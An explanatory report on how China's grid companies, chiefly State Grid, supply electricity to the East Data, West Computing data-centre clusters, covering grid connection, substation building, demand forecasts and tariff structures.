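# State Grid and Electricity Supply to China's East Data, West Computing Hubs

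## The computing hubs and the three grid companies that supply them

East Data, West Computing (东数西算) is a Chinese government plan that steers large data centres into eight regions, called national computing hubs, and within them into ten smaller areas, called clusters. Three grid companies supply the hubs with electricity. State Grid Corporation of China, which runs about four-fifths of the country's grid, supplies five hubs through its regional companies: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu and Ningxia. China Southern Power Grid (Southern Grid) supplies Guizhou and the Greater Bay Area hub, whose only cluster is in Guangdong. Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government and is not part of State Grid, supplies the cluster in Inner Mongolia.

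Computing still uses a small share of the electricity these companies deliver, but that share is growing quickly. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, Caixin, June 2026) reports that computing in China used 82.4 billion kilowatt-hours in 2019, or 1.3 percent of national consumption, and 196 billion in 2025, or 1.9 percent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, expects 500 billion by 2030, or 700 billion if AI use explodes. These numbers depend heavily on what is counted. *Five Things to Know About China's Mega East-West Data Center Plan*, written by Caixin reporters and published by Sixth Tone in 2022, puts data centres at 2.7 percent of consumption in 2020, which cannot come from the same series as the 2019 and 2025 figures.

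### How the plan took shape

*Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the plan to the development strategy of Guizhou, a province in the southwest. Provincial leaders proposed the Gui'an New Area in 2011 and used Guizhou's cool weather and hydropower to attract data centres. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the area in 2014, and Tencent, Huawei, Apple and the three state telecom operators built there. In December 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, published guidance on a national system of data centres. On 24 May 2021 the commission and three other central agencies issued the scheme that named the eight hubs.

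Under that scheme, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, the four regions with many users (Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze Delta, the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing) should fit data centres in and around their cities to the land, energy and water available. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which have plentiful renewable energy and suitable climates, should take non-urgent work from across the country, such as offline analysis and backup. The populous hubs could start with up to two clusters each and the others with one, for a maximum of twelve. There are ten clusters because Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and the Greater Bay Area have only one each.

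The case for moving data centres west rested on crowding in the east, where land and energy were short. According to Sixth Tone's 2022 article, the east had nearly 80 percent of China's 4.15 million data centre racks at the end of 2021. The article also reported that western data centres were using only 30 to 40 percent of their capacity, compared with about two-thirds in the east, so the west already had many unused racks when the government decided to build more there.

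The commission approved the hubs in two rounds. It announced the four western hubs in December 2021, as Smolaks (2022) reported in *China’s Economic Planners Launch Four More National Data Center Clusters*, and the other four the following February. *Green Light for Mega Project to Ramp Up Computing Capacity* (Wang, 2022) gives 17 February 2022 as the approval date for all eight hubs and ten clusters.

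At first, companies that built elsewhere only missed out on local incentives. In July 2024 the central government tightened its policy with an action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, under which new large data centres should go first into the clusters. The plan also set a target for the hub regions to receive at least 60 percent of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Inner Mongolia's government had introduced a stricter policy a month earlier. *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅, 2024) states that any new data centre of 3,000 standard racks or more should in principle go into the Horinger cluster, and that projects that go elsewhere lose the policy support. A standard rack is a server cabinet rated at 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 7.5 megawatts of computing equipment.

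Computing centers are not banned outside the hubs. Datong, a coal city in Shanxi, is outside them, and its computing industry used more than 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Zhao and colleagues. That is roughly 3 percent of their national figure.

### What a grid company does and does not do

A Chinese grid company owns the power lines and the substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage, and it connects customers to them. Its dispatchers tell power stations how much to generate so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. Other companies own most of the power stations, and the state decides what the grid company may charge for the use of its network.

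China's 1995 electricity law, *中华人民共和国电力法*, listed power producers and grid operators as distinct kinds of business, but the State Power Corporation went on to hold both. The State Council ended this in 2002. Its order No. 5 of that year, cited by Sun, Zhang and colleagues in *Analysis on the competition of generating market in the ongoing power market*, required generating groups to separate from grid companies. The reform split the State Power Corporation into two grid companies, five generating groups and four service companies. Southern Grid took Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan, and State Grid took most of the rest. The separation was not quite complete, since State Grid began with 6.47 gigawatts of generating capacity.

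Investors still confuse these roles. In May 2026 Datang, one of the generating groups, opened a 500-megawatt solar plant for the data centres at Zhongwei in Ningxia. Shares in its listed subsidiary, Datang International, rose more than 130 percent in a month. Caixin pointed out, however, that the subsidiary had invested only in generation and had no part in running the computing centre. The company issued eight risk warnings and told investors that it had no joint computing and power project in operation. A third party, State Grid's regional company, owns the public grid in Ningxia.

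Only the government may set the transmission and distribution tariff, which is the price for using the grid. The interim rules, *输配电价管理暂行办法* (国家发改委, 2005), define it as the price of connection, interconnection, delivery and sales services. In May 2023 the commission set the provincial grids' tariffs for a new regulatory period (国家发展改革委, 2023). It addressed the notice to the provincial planning agencies and three grid companies: State Grid, Southern Grid and Inner Mongolia Power. It also ordered the grid companies to report, by the end of May each year, their assets, costs, revenue, load and the capacity that customers had applied for.

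A commercial customer's bill consists of the tariff, the electricity itself, line losses, system operating costs and government surcharges. Grid companies also buy power on behalf of customers who do not buy it in the market themselves.

### The ten clusters and their suppliers

*国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (李, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a Tsinghua University index of green computing, lists the places that make up each cluster. In most cases, the province determines which grid company supplies a cluster. Hebei and Inner Mongolia need more care because each is divided between two companies.

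| Hub | Cluster | Places | Grid company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai, Zhangbei and Xuanhua, Hebei | State Grid Jibei |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze Delta demonstration zone | Qingpu, Shanghai; Wujiang, Jiangsu; Jiashan, Zhejiang | State Grid Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Jiujiang, Yijiang and Wuwei, Anhui | State Grid Anhui |
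| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Shuangliu, Pidu and Jianyang, Sichuan | State Grid Sichuan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Shuitu, Bishan and the Chongqing economic development zone | State Grid Chongqing |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng | State Grid Gansu |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Western Cloud Base | State Grid Ningxia |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Shaoguan high-tech zone, Guangdong | Southern Grid's Guangdong company |
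| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an electronic information park | Southern Grid's Guizhou company |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area; Jining park, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia Power |

A list of China's grid companies on the Shanghai government's website, *电网企业名单*, includes a matching provincial company for every row of the table except Zhangjiakou's. The list is undated, uses some old names and omits State Grid Jibei. Jibei means northern Hebei, the part of the province that includes Zhangjiakou, and a manager at that company's research institute described the strain of computing load on the grid to Caixin. Stokols provides a second confirmation for Gui'an, describing how the local administration worked with Guizhou Power Grid, a Southern Grid subsidiary, on a pilot electricity market. Smaller independent grid companies operate in parts of Sichuan and Chongqing, but the clusters there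 are around the two big cities, on State Grid's network.

State Grid thus has seven of the ten clusters, but its share of the computing is smaller than that count suggests. 李 and colleagues give rack numbers at the end of 2023 for the five areas that score highest in their index. Horinger New Area had 177,000 standard racks and Gui'an 153,000, both outside State Grid's territory. Zhongwei had 87,000, Zhangbei 79,000 and the Jining park 38,000. The gap is narrower for racks in use, because Zhongwei had filled 89.6 percent of its racks and Zhangbei 85 percent, against about 60 percent at Horinger and Gui'an, but the order is the same. A research centre in Horinger co-published the index, which ranks Horinger first, so there is reason to rely more on the rack counts than on the ranking.

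The figure for Zhongwei also sits awkwardly with Stokols's judgement, from March 2025, that the Gansu and Ningxia hubs were still thinly established.

### Inner Mongolia's two grids

The Inner Mongolia cluster gets its electricity from Inner Mongolia Power (内蒙古电力), which runs the separate western, or Mengxi, grid. State Grid's company in the region is State Grid East Inner Mongolia (内蒙古东部电力), whose territory includes Chifeng, where Tencent set up a small computing experiment in a zero-carbon industrial park in 2025. The two companies' Chinese names differ by the word for "eastern", which probably explains some of the common confusion about who supplies the cluster. The Shanghai list puts the eastern company among State Grid's subsidiaries and Inner Mongolia Power among the independent local companies.

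Both parts of the cluster are in the west. The regional government defines the cluster as Horinger New Area, just south of the regional capital Hohhot, and the Jining Big Data Industrial Park in the city of Ulanqab. The Tsinghua researchers write that Horinger takes its power from the Mengxi grid, which the autonomous region owns, and that the Jining park benefits from Mengxi's low prices. Caixin also reports that Ulanqab is on the Mengxi grid.

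The mistake matters more as Ulanqab grows. The city is 300 kilometres from Beijing, with a network delay of 4.2 milliseconds, and Zhao and colleagues report that it has contracted more than 5 million standard racks. At 2.5 kilowatts each, that would be 12.5 gigawatts of computing equipment. The Jining park had only 38,000 racks at the end of 2023, so most of the contracted capacity may be years away or may never be built. Inner Mongolia Power will have to connect whatever is built there, unless the data centres arrange their own supply.

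### What the borders change for a data centre

A data centre's location determines which company it applies to for a connection, which tariff table it pays under and which power market it can most easily buy in. These depend mostly on the province, even within State Grid's territory. The Yangtze Delta demonstration zone is one cluster in the national plan, but it spans Qingpu, Wujiang and Jiashan, which are in three different provincial-level jurisdictions. A different State Grid company serves each one, with its own tariff table. Power markets also differ. Guangdong runs a spot market, where prices move with supply and demand over the day, and Caixin cites the Mengxi grid's flexible pricing as one reason Centrin Data opened a base in Ulanqab in July 2025.

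The 2024 action plan requires new data centres in all the hubs, whichever grid company supplies them, to draw more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. It also caps their power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.2. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, so a value of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add a fifth to what the computing equipment uses. At the end of 2023 the average PUE was 1.21 in Horinger New Area, 1.25 at Zhongwei and 1.3 at Gui'an. Existing data centres on all three companies' grids therefore averaged above the limit that the plan set for new ones.

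Electricity crosses the borders too. Zhongwei lies on the routes that carry power from west to east, and Guizhou sends power out of the province under the same national programme. In the early 2010s, State Grid planned an ultra-high-voltage line to Weifang in Shandong from western Inner Mongolia, which is in Inner Mongolia Power's territory. In June 2026, Chongqing's government backed a computing base in Xinjiang, a region in none of the eight hubs, as part of the city's own computing supply, in 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026).

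## How data centres are connected and where the capacity comes from

### From application to switching on

A developer who wants to connect a data centre tells the grid company how many megawatts it needs, where and by what date. The grid company's engineers check whether nearby lines and transformers can carry the load, including when one of them is out of service. They reply with a supply scheme, which sets the voltage, the substations that will feed the site and the point where the customer's property begins. The customer builds everything on its side of that point. The grid company then inspects the work, signs a supply contract, installs the meters and switches on the power, often in stages as the halls fill.

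Grid planning in the clusters often starts before data centres apply for a connection. State Grid's Zhongwei branch collects each project's expected demand and draws up its grid plans in advance, according to China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026). Ningxia's planning officials also estimate the data centres' demand year by year and try to keep grid construction slightly ahead of it, according to 谷's *“瓦特”这样变“比特”* (2026).

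The voltage at which a data centre connects to the grid depends largely on the size of its load. Wires heat up with the current they carry, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A load of 300 megawatts would need about 17,000 amperes at 10 kilovolts but fewer than 800 at 220 kilovolts. A small data centre can therefore take 10 kilovolts from a public substation, while a campus of several hundred megawatts needs its own 220-kilovolt substation, or several at 110 kilovolts, to lower the voltage for its buildings.

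Operators of large data centres also want two independent feeds, so that a fault on one line or in one substation does not cut off their power. Batteries and diesel generators provide temporary power if both feeds fail. *算电协同护航广东“智能经济”提质奋进* (王, 许 and 刘, 2026), an article that presents the work of Southern Grid's Guangdong company, reports that investment in such double supplies in Shaoguan has reached 1.7 billion yuan. Each supply there uses two substations and two physically separate lines, and the load switches over automatically after a fault.

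### A substation in Datong

Datong, a coal city in Shanxi, is outside the ten clusters but inside State Grid's territory. A 500-kilovolt substation built by State Grid Shanxi opened in the city's Yanggao county in autumn 2026, according to 太原新闻网's *山西省“十五五”首个500千伏变电站建成投运* (2026). Zhao and colleagues report that computing accounts for 26.2 percent of the load on Datong's grid and used more electricity in 2025 than the city's traditional coal industry.

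Huoshanyun (火山云), one of Datong's data centre companies, will build a 220-kilovolt substation and the lines to it for an extension of its campus in Guangling county. The environmental report, *火山云太行算力中心项目二期扩容220kV输变电工程* (火山云, 2026), gives a total cost of 229.86 million yuan. The substation will serve four new data halls through 72 outgoing circuits at 10 kilovolts.

The new substation will have three transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each. For a data centre, a megavolt-ampere is close to a megawatt. The campus already has a substation of the same size, which runs two transformers and keeps the third on standby. If the new one works the same way, it will supply about 300 megawatts from 450 megavolt-amperes of transformer capacity.

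The campus will be connected in two stages because the substation that should eventually feed it does not exist yet. In the first stage, Huoshanyun will cut into the existing line between its older substation and the Huquan station, and loop it through the new substation. This requires only half a kilometre of new route and five towers. The two customer substations will then sit in a chain between Huquan and another station, Shizhuang, so power can reach them from both directions.

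The final stage depends on Datong East, a planned 500-kilovolt station that was still going through its own environmental approval in March 2026. When it opens, Huoshanyun will run two circuits from it over 21.5 kilometres, one to each of its substations, and retire the link between the substations. The new circuits will share towers, so one collapsed tower could cut both. But each substation should keep its older line to a different station, so it would still have two sources.

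The city approved the project in September 2025. Huoshanyun consulted eight county bodies about the route, including the water bureau and the local military office. The natural resources bureau warned that part of the line crossed protected farmland and asked the company to follow roads and ditches where it could. Construction was due to run from April 2026 to March 2028, although another page of the same document gives 18 months instead of 24. On the 24-month schedule, the project would be completed about two and a half years after the city approved it.

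A substation inside an existing campus can be built much faster. *中联绿色大数据产业基地三期220kV变电站项目* (山西中云智谷, 2026) allows six months and 150 million yuan for one at another Datong data centre. The lines and stations outside the campus take longer, and customers cannot always build those themselves.

### Why racks are a poor guide to megawatts

Planners often estimate a data centre's load by multiplying its number of standard racks by 2.5 kilowatts for the computing equipment, then by the PUE for the whole site. An official at Zhongwei's data bureau told 谷 that the city had 230,000 standard racks in operation at the end of 2025. That makes 575 megawatts of computing equipment, or 690 megawatts in total at an assumed PUE of 1.2. China Daily reported that the actual load of Zhongwei's cloud computing industry had doubled in a year to 313.5 megawatts in May 2026. This is about 45 percent of the calculated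 total.

The comparison is rough because the load figure, 313.5 megawatts, could be a peak or an average and is up to five months newer than the rack count. If more racks had opened in that time, the real share may be lower. At Zhongwei's late-2023 average PUE of 1.25, the share would be 44 percent.

Daily swings in demand probably explain little of the gap. The generating group Datang plans its supply to Zhongwei around 105 megawatts of existing load that uses 0.74 terawatt-hours a year and 192 megawatts of new load that uses 1.55. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) These figures imply load factors (average power as a share of peak power) of 80 and 92 percent. If Datang is right, the data centres run steadily once they are busy. The gap more likely arises because many racks are empty or partly filled, or hold servers that draw less than 2.5 kilowatts per rack.

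Cabinets can now draw far more power than the standard rack used in planning. At a computing centre in Ulanqab with 160 megawatts of supply, each cabinet can draw more than 20 kilowatts, according to 人民网's *“电”量映活力 业态添“新”意* (2026). Each therefore counts as at least eight standard racks, so confusing the two units would make capacity estimates wrong by that factor.

Grid planners who track only rack counts can also miss growth. In early July 2026, the Qingyang cluster had just over 102,000 standard racks and 150,000 petaflops of computing capacity, according to 中国能源报 (2026). By late October it had just over 110,000 racks and 306,000 petaflops, according to 李 (2026), in *5个月建成一栋机楼 走进庆阳数据中心看算力网建设的奥妙*. Computing capacity doubled while the number of racks rose by about 8 percent. The electricity load may not have doubled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

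### What the grid companies have built

In Zhongwei, State Grid has built 110-kilovolt substations and switching stations for the main computing projects. These stations draw on Ningxia's much larger regional network. According to *塞上绿电* (张, 闫 and 史, 2025), an advertisement for State Grid Ningxia, the network has twelve 750-kilovolt substations, four of them added between 2021 and 2025, and a 330-kilovolt ring that includes Zhongwei. Datang has separately built four 110-kilovolt lines and two switching stations to bring its solar power to the data centres.

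Qingyang has more left to build. In 2022 the city and State Grid Gansu commissioned a joint power plan from a national engineering institute. By July 2026 the 110-kilovolt Wenquan substation was in service. Two more substations were under construction and due to be finished between the end of 2026 and early 2027: the 330-kilovolt Deshang substation, with its 110-kilovolt lines, and a second 110-kilovolt substation north of the computing park. Li Chengxue, who heads the development department at State Grid Gansu, told 中国能源报 that these would meet the cluster's needs for now and for some time to come.

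Whether they will depends on how fast the cluster grows, and forecasts of that can be far too high. Qingyang was to have 300,000 standard racks by the end of 2025, according to *The core of East and West calculation* (2022), from the trade site Seetao. Those racks would hold 750 megawatts of computing equipment. Ten months after the deadline, the cluster had a little over a third of the planned racks.

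Published accounts of Qingyang give the number of racks and their computing capacity in petaflops, but not their electrical load. At full rated power and a PUE of 1.2, 110,000 racks would draw 330 megawatts. If they draw the same share of their rated power as Zhongwei's racks, the total would be closer to 150 megawatts.

Demand is now rising fast, though. *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破18万P* (安, 2026) reports that builders started 14 data centre buildings in Qingyang in the first half of 2026. In September the city signed an agreement with VNET, a data centre operator, for a gigawatt-scale campus (甘肃日报, *从“新赛道”跃向“主赛道”*, 2026). One gigawatt is three times the upper estimate of the whole cluster's demand today. The agreement is a statement of intent, and the substations now under construction may not have enough capacity for the campus.

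Zhao and colleagues report that data centres already use close to 30 percent of the electricity in Zhangjiakou, the cluster nearest Beijing. Satellite images give the best view of new grid equipment there. *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centres, describes a large substation at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus. The substation was visibly connected to transmission lines by September 2025, 16 months after construction at the campus started.

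The same pressures exist on Southern Grid's network. In Gui'an, the local power authorities built a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity. In Shaoguan, Southern Grid's Guangdong company had spent more than 650 million yuan on three substations by June 2026. The substations support 22 computing projects that would have 120,000 standard racks, or 300 megawatts of computing equipment, when complete.

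### The size of a single campus

A cluster's total demand can hide how much power a single customer wants at one site. *南方电网398家数据中心电量同比增长超两成* (林, 2026) reports that Southern Grid sold 15.7 terawatt-hours to 398 data centres in the first ten months of 2026. That is an average of 5.4 megawatts per data centre, while the largest AI campuses need dozens of times as much.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei campus has 169 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing equipment alone. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's campus near Hohhot at 170 megawatts, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts VNET's campus in Ulanqab at 221 megawatts. The Huawei and VNET campuses are both on Inner Mongolia Power's grid. Epoch AI derives these capacity estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment, models of how much heat that equipment can remove, and assumptions about the chips inside,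 rather than from meter readings.

How fast the campuses grow matters as much as their size. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus grew from 38 megawatts in July 2025 to 221 in December, as three more buildings opened. It expects that campus to reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027 and Huawei's to reach 351 in early 2028. For comparison, all the racks in Ulanqab's Jining park totalled 95 megawatts at the end of 2023.

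### Data centres are faster to build than substations

A large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a traditional substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build, according to Zhao and colleagues. If a grid company waits for a firm application before it starts planning a substation, it will therefore often finish the substation after the computing centre is built.

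The gap may be widening because some data centres are being built faster. In Qingyang, builders used prefabricated modules to finish one data centre building in about five months, roughly a year faster than with conventional methods.

Even a very large substation can be built in about a year. Workers in Ordos, in western Inner Mongolia, started building a 500-kilovolt substation in October 2025, and it went into service on 29 October 2026 (高, 2026, *鄂尔多斯首个自主运维的500千伏变电站投运*). It has two transformer banks of 1,200 megavolt-amperes and 30 kilometres of line, and mainly serves chemical plants and renewable energy. If construction can take only about a year, much of the three to five years must go on planning, land and approvals, where planning ahead of demand can save the most time.

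Building early for the full capacity a customer requests also risks leaving grid equipment idle if the servers never arrive. Some computing centres reach 80 percent use immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20 percent for years, and the grid company cannot see inside a private data centre to tell which kind it is. Charges for reserved capacity shift part of the cost of idle equipment to the customer.

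Qingyang's authorities report that the cluster uses more than 90 percent of its computing capacity, according to 甘肃日报's *庆阳智算规模再攀新高* (2026). The figure is encouraging, but it comes from local government and measures how busy the installed chips are, not how much of its contracted electrical capacity the site draws. Even there, power companies hesitate to invest. An industry participant told Tian and Jiang, in *When power meets computing*, that large investments were hard to justify because nobody knew how big computing demand would become.

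### Forecasts for 2030

The national forecasts differ by more than half. The table compares each forecast with the 196 terawatt-hours that computing used in 2025 and gives the yearly growth that forecast implies.

| Forecaster | Electricity use in 2030 | Share of national demand | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, expected case | 500 TWh | not given | 21% |
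| The same academy, if AI growth is explosive | 700 TWh | up to 5.3% | 29% |
| Wood Mackenzie, a research firm | 774 TWh | 6% | 32% |
| State Grid Energy Research Institute, scenario | 800 TWh | 6 to 7% | 32% |

China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports Wood Mackenzie's forecast, and Tian and Jiang report the State Grid institute's. The institute uses its figure as a starting point to calculate what such demand would require, so the figure is less a prediction than the other three.

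Recent growth fits the academy's range best. The China Electricity Council's index of electricity use by computing centres was 22.8 percent higher in August 2026 than a year before, and Southern Grid's sales to data centres rose 25.6 percent in the first ten months. If national electricity use by computing kept growing at those rates from 2025, it would reach roughly 550 to 610 terawatt-hours in 2030. Electricity use in the official category "internet data services" is growing faster, by 44 percent in the first half of 2026, but it totalled only 49.4 terawatt-hours in those six months, so the category covers only part of what the forecasts count.

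These figures are no reason to expect a national electricity shortage. China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, and its demand already grows by about 5 percent a year. Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities, told Caixin that AI might add 50 to 100 terawatt-hours a year, which is at most about 1 percent of the 2025 total.

Power at a given moment is harder to guarantee than energy over a year. Spread evenly over a year, 800 terawatt-hours would be a constant 91 gigawatts, which the grid would have to supply even on windless nights. The State Grid institute estimates that its scenario would require another 120 gigawatts of reliable capacity and more than 2 trillion yuan.

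State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030. That money is for its whole network, so the total is little help in judging whether a particular cluster will get its substations in time. Wood Mackenzie expects limits on local grids to push some new data centres out of the hubs and into other areas rich in renewable energy. Datong's growth outside the clusters suggests that developers will build where they can get power.

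### Exporting power from the same places

Two of the western clusters are beside some of China's largest power export lines. The Ningxia-Hunan line starts in Zhongwei and began commercial operation in October 2025. State Grid Ningxia says the line can carry 8 gigawatts, which raised Ningxia's export capacity from 14 to 22 gigawatts. The company also says the line is designed to send Hunan more than 36 terawatt-hours a year, with more than half coming from renewable energy. Datang's plan for Zhongwei's data centres covers 2.29 terawatt-hours a year, about 6 percent of what the line is designed to send.

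Qingyang's line to Shandong, also of 8 gigawatts, has been operating for longer. It delivered 33.2 terawatt-hours from the start of 2026 to 22 September, according to 甘肃日报's *100天每日稳定送电超1亿千瓦时的背后* (2026). Even at the upper estimate of 330 megawatts, Qingyang's data centres would have used about 2.1 terawatt-hours over the same period.

Western China has far more electricity than its data centres need, but they cannot draw it directly from the lines that export it. The converter station at the Qingyang end of one such line is in Xifeng, the same district as the computing cluster. It takes in power at 750 kilovolts, converts it to direct current and sends it east. Electricity for the data centres a few kilometres away has to be stepped down through 330- and 110-kilovolt substations, some of which State Grid was still building in the second half of 2026.

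## What data centres pay for electricity

Markets set the largest part of a data centre's electricity bill, and government decisions set most of the rest. The grid company usually collects the money and passes most of it on to generators and public funds. It keeps the transmission and distribution tariff, which is about a fifth of the bill in the example below.

### The parts of the bill

State Grid Henan's price table for August 2026 shows how the parts of an electricity price add up. Henan is not in a hub, so its figures are only an illustration, but the same national rules apply there. The table covers businesses that have the grid company buy electricity for them. The figures below are for a customer connected at 220 kilovolts with a load factor of 80 percent, which is realistic for a busy data centre.

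| Part of the bill | Yuan per kWh | Who sets it | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.451 | The power market | Generators |
| Line losses | 0.021 | The market price and a state-set loss rate | Generators |
| Grid tariff, charge per kilowatt-hour | 0.098 | National Development and Reform Commission | Grid company |
| Grid tariff, charge for highest demand | 0.052 | National Development and Reform Commission | Grid company |
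| System operation | 0.037 | Government rules and the market | Mostly power stations |
| Government surcharges | 0.029 | Government | Public funds |

The total is about 0.69 yuan, of which the electricity itself accounts for 66 percent and the grid tariff for 22 percent. Most of the system operation charge pays coal-fired power stations for being available, whether or not they run. About two-thirds of the surcharges support renewable energy.

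The tariff covers more than the customer's own use of the grid. It includes a cross-subsidy, according to a Guangdong price table for April 2026, through which businesses help keep prices low for other users such as households and farms.

The market price can move much more than the grid tariff. In State Grid Henan's June table, electricity cost 0.319 yuan and system operation 0.118. By August, electricity cost 0.133 yuan more and system operation 0.081 less. The price per kilowatt-hour at 220 kilovolts, before the demand charge, rose by 0.052 yuan, although the grid tariff fell by 0.005. Because a low market price can come with a high system charge, anyone who compares provinces on the market price alone may not pick the cheapest.

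A data centre that buys its own electricity in the market pays its contract price instead of the first line of the table, and still pays the other lines. In Henan, a customer that leaves the market without good reason and returns to buying from the grid company pays one and a half times the normal purchase price, which would have been 0.68 yuan in August.

The price also varies by time of day. Henan's customers at 220 kilovolts paid 0.33 yuan in the cheapest hours that month and 1.22 yuan in the most expensive. A data centre that runs steadily pays every rate over the course of the day.

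### Paying for capacity

Under the two-part grid tariff, customers pay partly for the capacity they take up, even if they use little electricity. The commission's 2023 tariff notice applied it to businesses with at least 315 kilovolt-amperes of transformer capacity, although existing customers on a one-part tariff could stay on that tariff. That much capacity can supply only about 105 standard racks at a PUE of 1.2, so almost any data centre in a cluster is above the threshold.

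At Henan's rate of 30.4 yuan per kilowatt a month, a data centre with a peak demand of 100 megawatts pays a demand charge of 3.04 million yuan a month. With a load factor of 80 percent, it uses 58.4 million kilowatt-hours in an average month, so the charge comes to 0.052 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At 40 percent, it uses half as much electricity, so the same charge comes to 0.104 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

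Steady use therefore gives data centres an advantage over most large customers. In Henan, customers on two-part tariffs at 110 kilovolts and above have an average load factor of 46 percent. At that load factor, the demand charge works out to about 0.09 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

Customers can pay for their transformer capacity instead of their peak demand. In Henan, the capacity charge is 19 yuan per kilovolt-ampere a month. Paying for demand is cheaper as long as the peak in kilowatts stays below 62.5 percent of the transformer capacity in kilovolt-amperes. The break-even point was almost the same in every hub province under the 2023 tariffs.

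Data centres tend to have spare transformers, which favours paying for peak demand rather than transformer capacity. If the 100-megawatt site had two 100-megavolt-ampere transformers, either of which could carry the full load, it would pay 3.8 million yuan a month for capacity or 3.04 million for demand. If the site were mostly empty and peaked at 30 megawatts, the demand charge would fall to 0.91 million yuan, while the capacity charge would stay at 3.8 million.

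The tariff is a weaker defence against overbuilding because developers can choose the demand charge. A developer that asks for 100 megawatts and uses 30 can avoid paying for most of the idle capacity this way, even though the grid company has built the substation. Since the state sets tariffs to cover approved costs plus a reasonable return, other customers may have to pay for it.

The 2023 notice also gave a 10 percent discount on the demand charge to customers that used at least 260 kilowatt-hours a month for each kilovolt-ampere of their transformer capacity. At a load factor of 80 percent, the site with two transformers would use 292 kilowatt-hours per kilovolt-ampere and save about 304,000 yuan a month. At 40 percent, it would use 146 and get no discount.

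### What changed in August 2026

The commission's new tariffs, in its notice No. 1077 of 2026 (发改价格〔2026〕1077号), took effect on 1 August 2026, as the business news outlet 第一财经 reported. They cover the fourth three-year tariff period. Overall they are stable, but in most regions the charge per kilowatt-hour fell and the charges for capacity and demand rose, according to 赵 and 范 (2026), in *新一轮电网“过路费”出炉 工商业用电成本将如何变化？*

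*输配电价新政落地* (郭, 2026) reports that in about 20 provinces, the two-part tariff's charge per kilowatt-hour fell, mostly by less than 5 percent, while the capacity and demand charges rose by 3 to 5 percent. The commission also separated the costs behind the one-part and two-part tariffs. A manager at an electricity retailer told 郭 that many provinces had previously mixed these costs, so high-voltage customers subsidised the low-voltage network.

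郭's account does not mention the 10 percent discount, so data centres should not assume that it continues.

The same manager called data centres big winners from the change. He estimated that a data centre using 100 million kilowatt-hours a year would save at least several hundred thousand yuan from a 5 percent cut in the charge per kilowatt-hour. His estimate is right for the cut alone, which would save 490,000 yuan at Henan's rates. But if the demand charge also rose by 3 to 5 percent, a data centre with a load factor of 80 percent would lose a third to a half of that saving.

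The gain could disappear in the west. Western Inner Mongolia's charge per kilowatt-hour was already less than half of Henan's, so cutting it by 5 percent would save only about 230,000 yuan, while a 3 to 5 percent rise in the demand charge would add 160,000 to 270,000 yuan.

Lower line losses reduce electricity bills slightly. Analysts at Huatai Securities calculated that the average loss rate that customers pay for fell by 0.46 percentage points, which saves about 0.002 yuan per kilowatt-hour at Henan's August price. In Guizhou the rate fell from 4.73 to 4.5 percent, according to 贵州广播电视台's *贵州新一轮输配电价有调整，8月起执行* (2026).

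### Grid charges in the hubs

The table gives the two-part tariffs the commission set in 2023, which applied until the end of July 2026. The last column adds the demand charge to the charge per kilowatt-hour for a customer at 220 kilovolts with a load factor of 80 percent.

| Grid | Yuan per kWh, 110 kV | Yuan per kWh, 220 kV | Demand, yuan per kW a month, 110 kV | Demand, yuan per kW a month, 220 kV | Line-loss rate | Total at 220 kV, yuan per kWh |
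|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong (average, without Shenzhen) | 0.0734 | 0.0457 | 31.0 | 26.1 | 3.31% | 0.090 |
| Ningxia | 0.0600 | 0.0521 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 2.59% | 0.096 |
| Western Inner Mongolia | 0.0525 | 0.0455 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 3.07% | 0.099 |
| Guizhou | 0.0777 | 0.0529 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 4.73% | 0.104 |
| Gansu (large industry) | 0.0764 | 0.0658 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 2.31% | 0.122 |
| Jibei | 0.0972 | 0.0912 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 4.00% | 0.150 |

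Price changes of a few percent in 2026 could reorder adjacent rows in this table, but they would not close the gap between Ningxia and Jibei. For a data centre using 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, that gap was about 5.5 million yuan. Raising the load factor from 40 to 80 percent would save about the same amount at Henan's demand rate.

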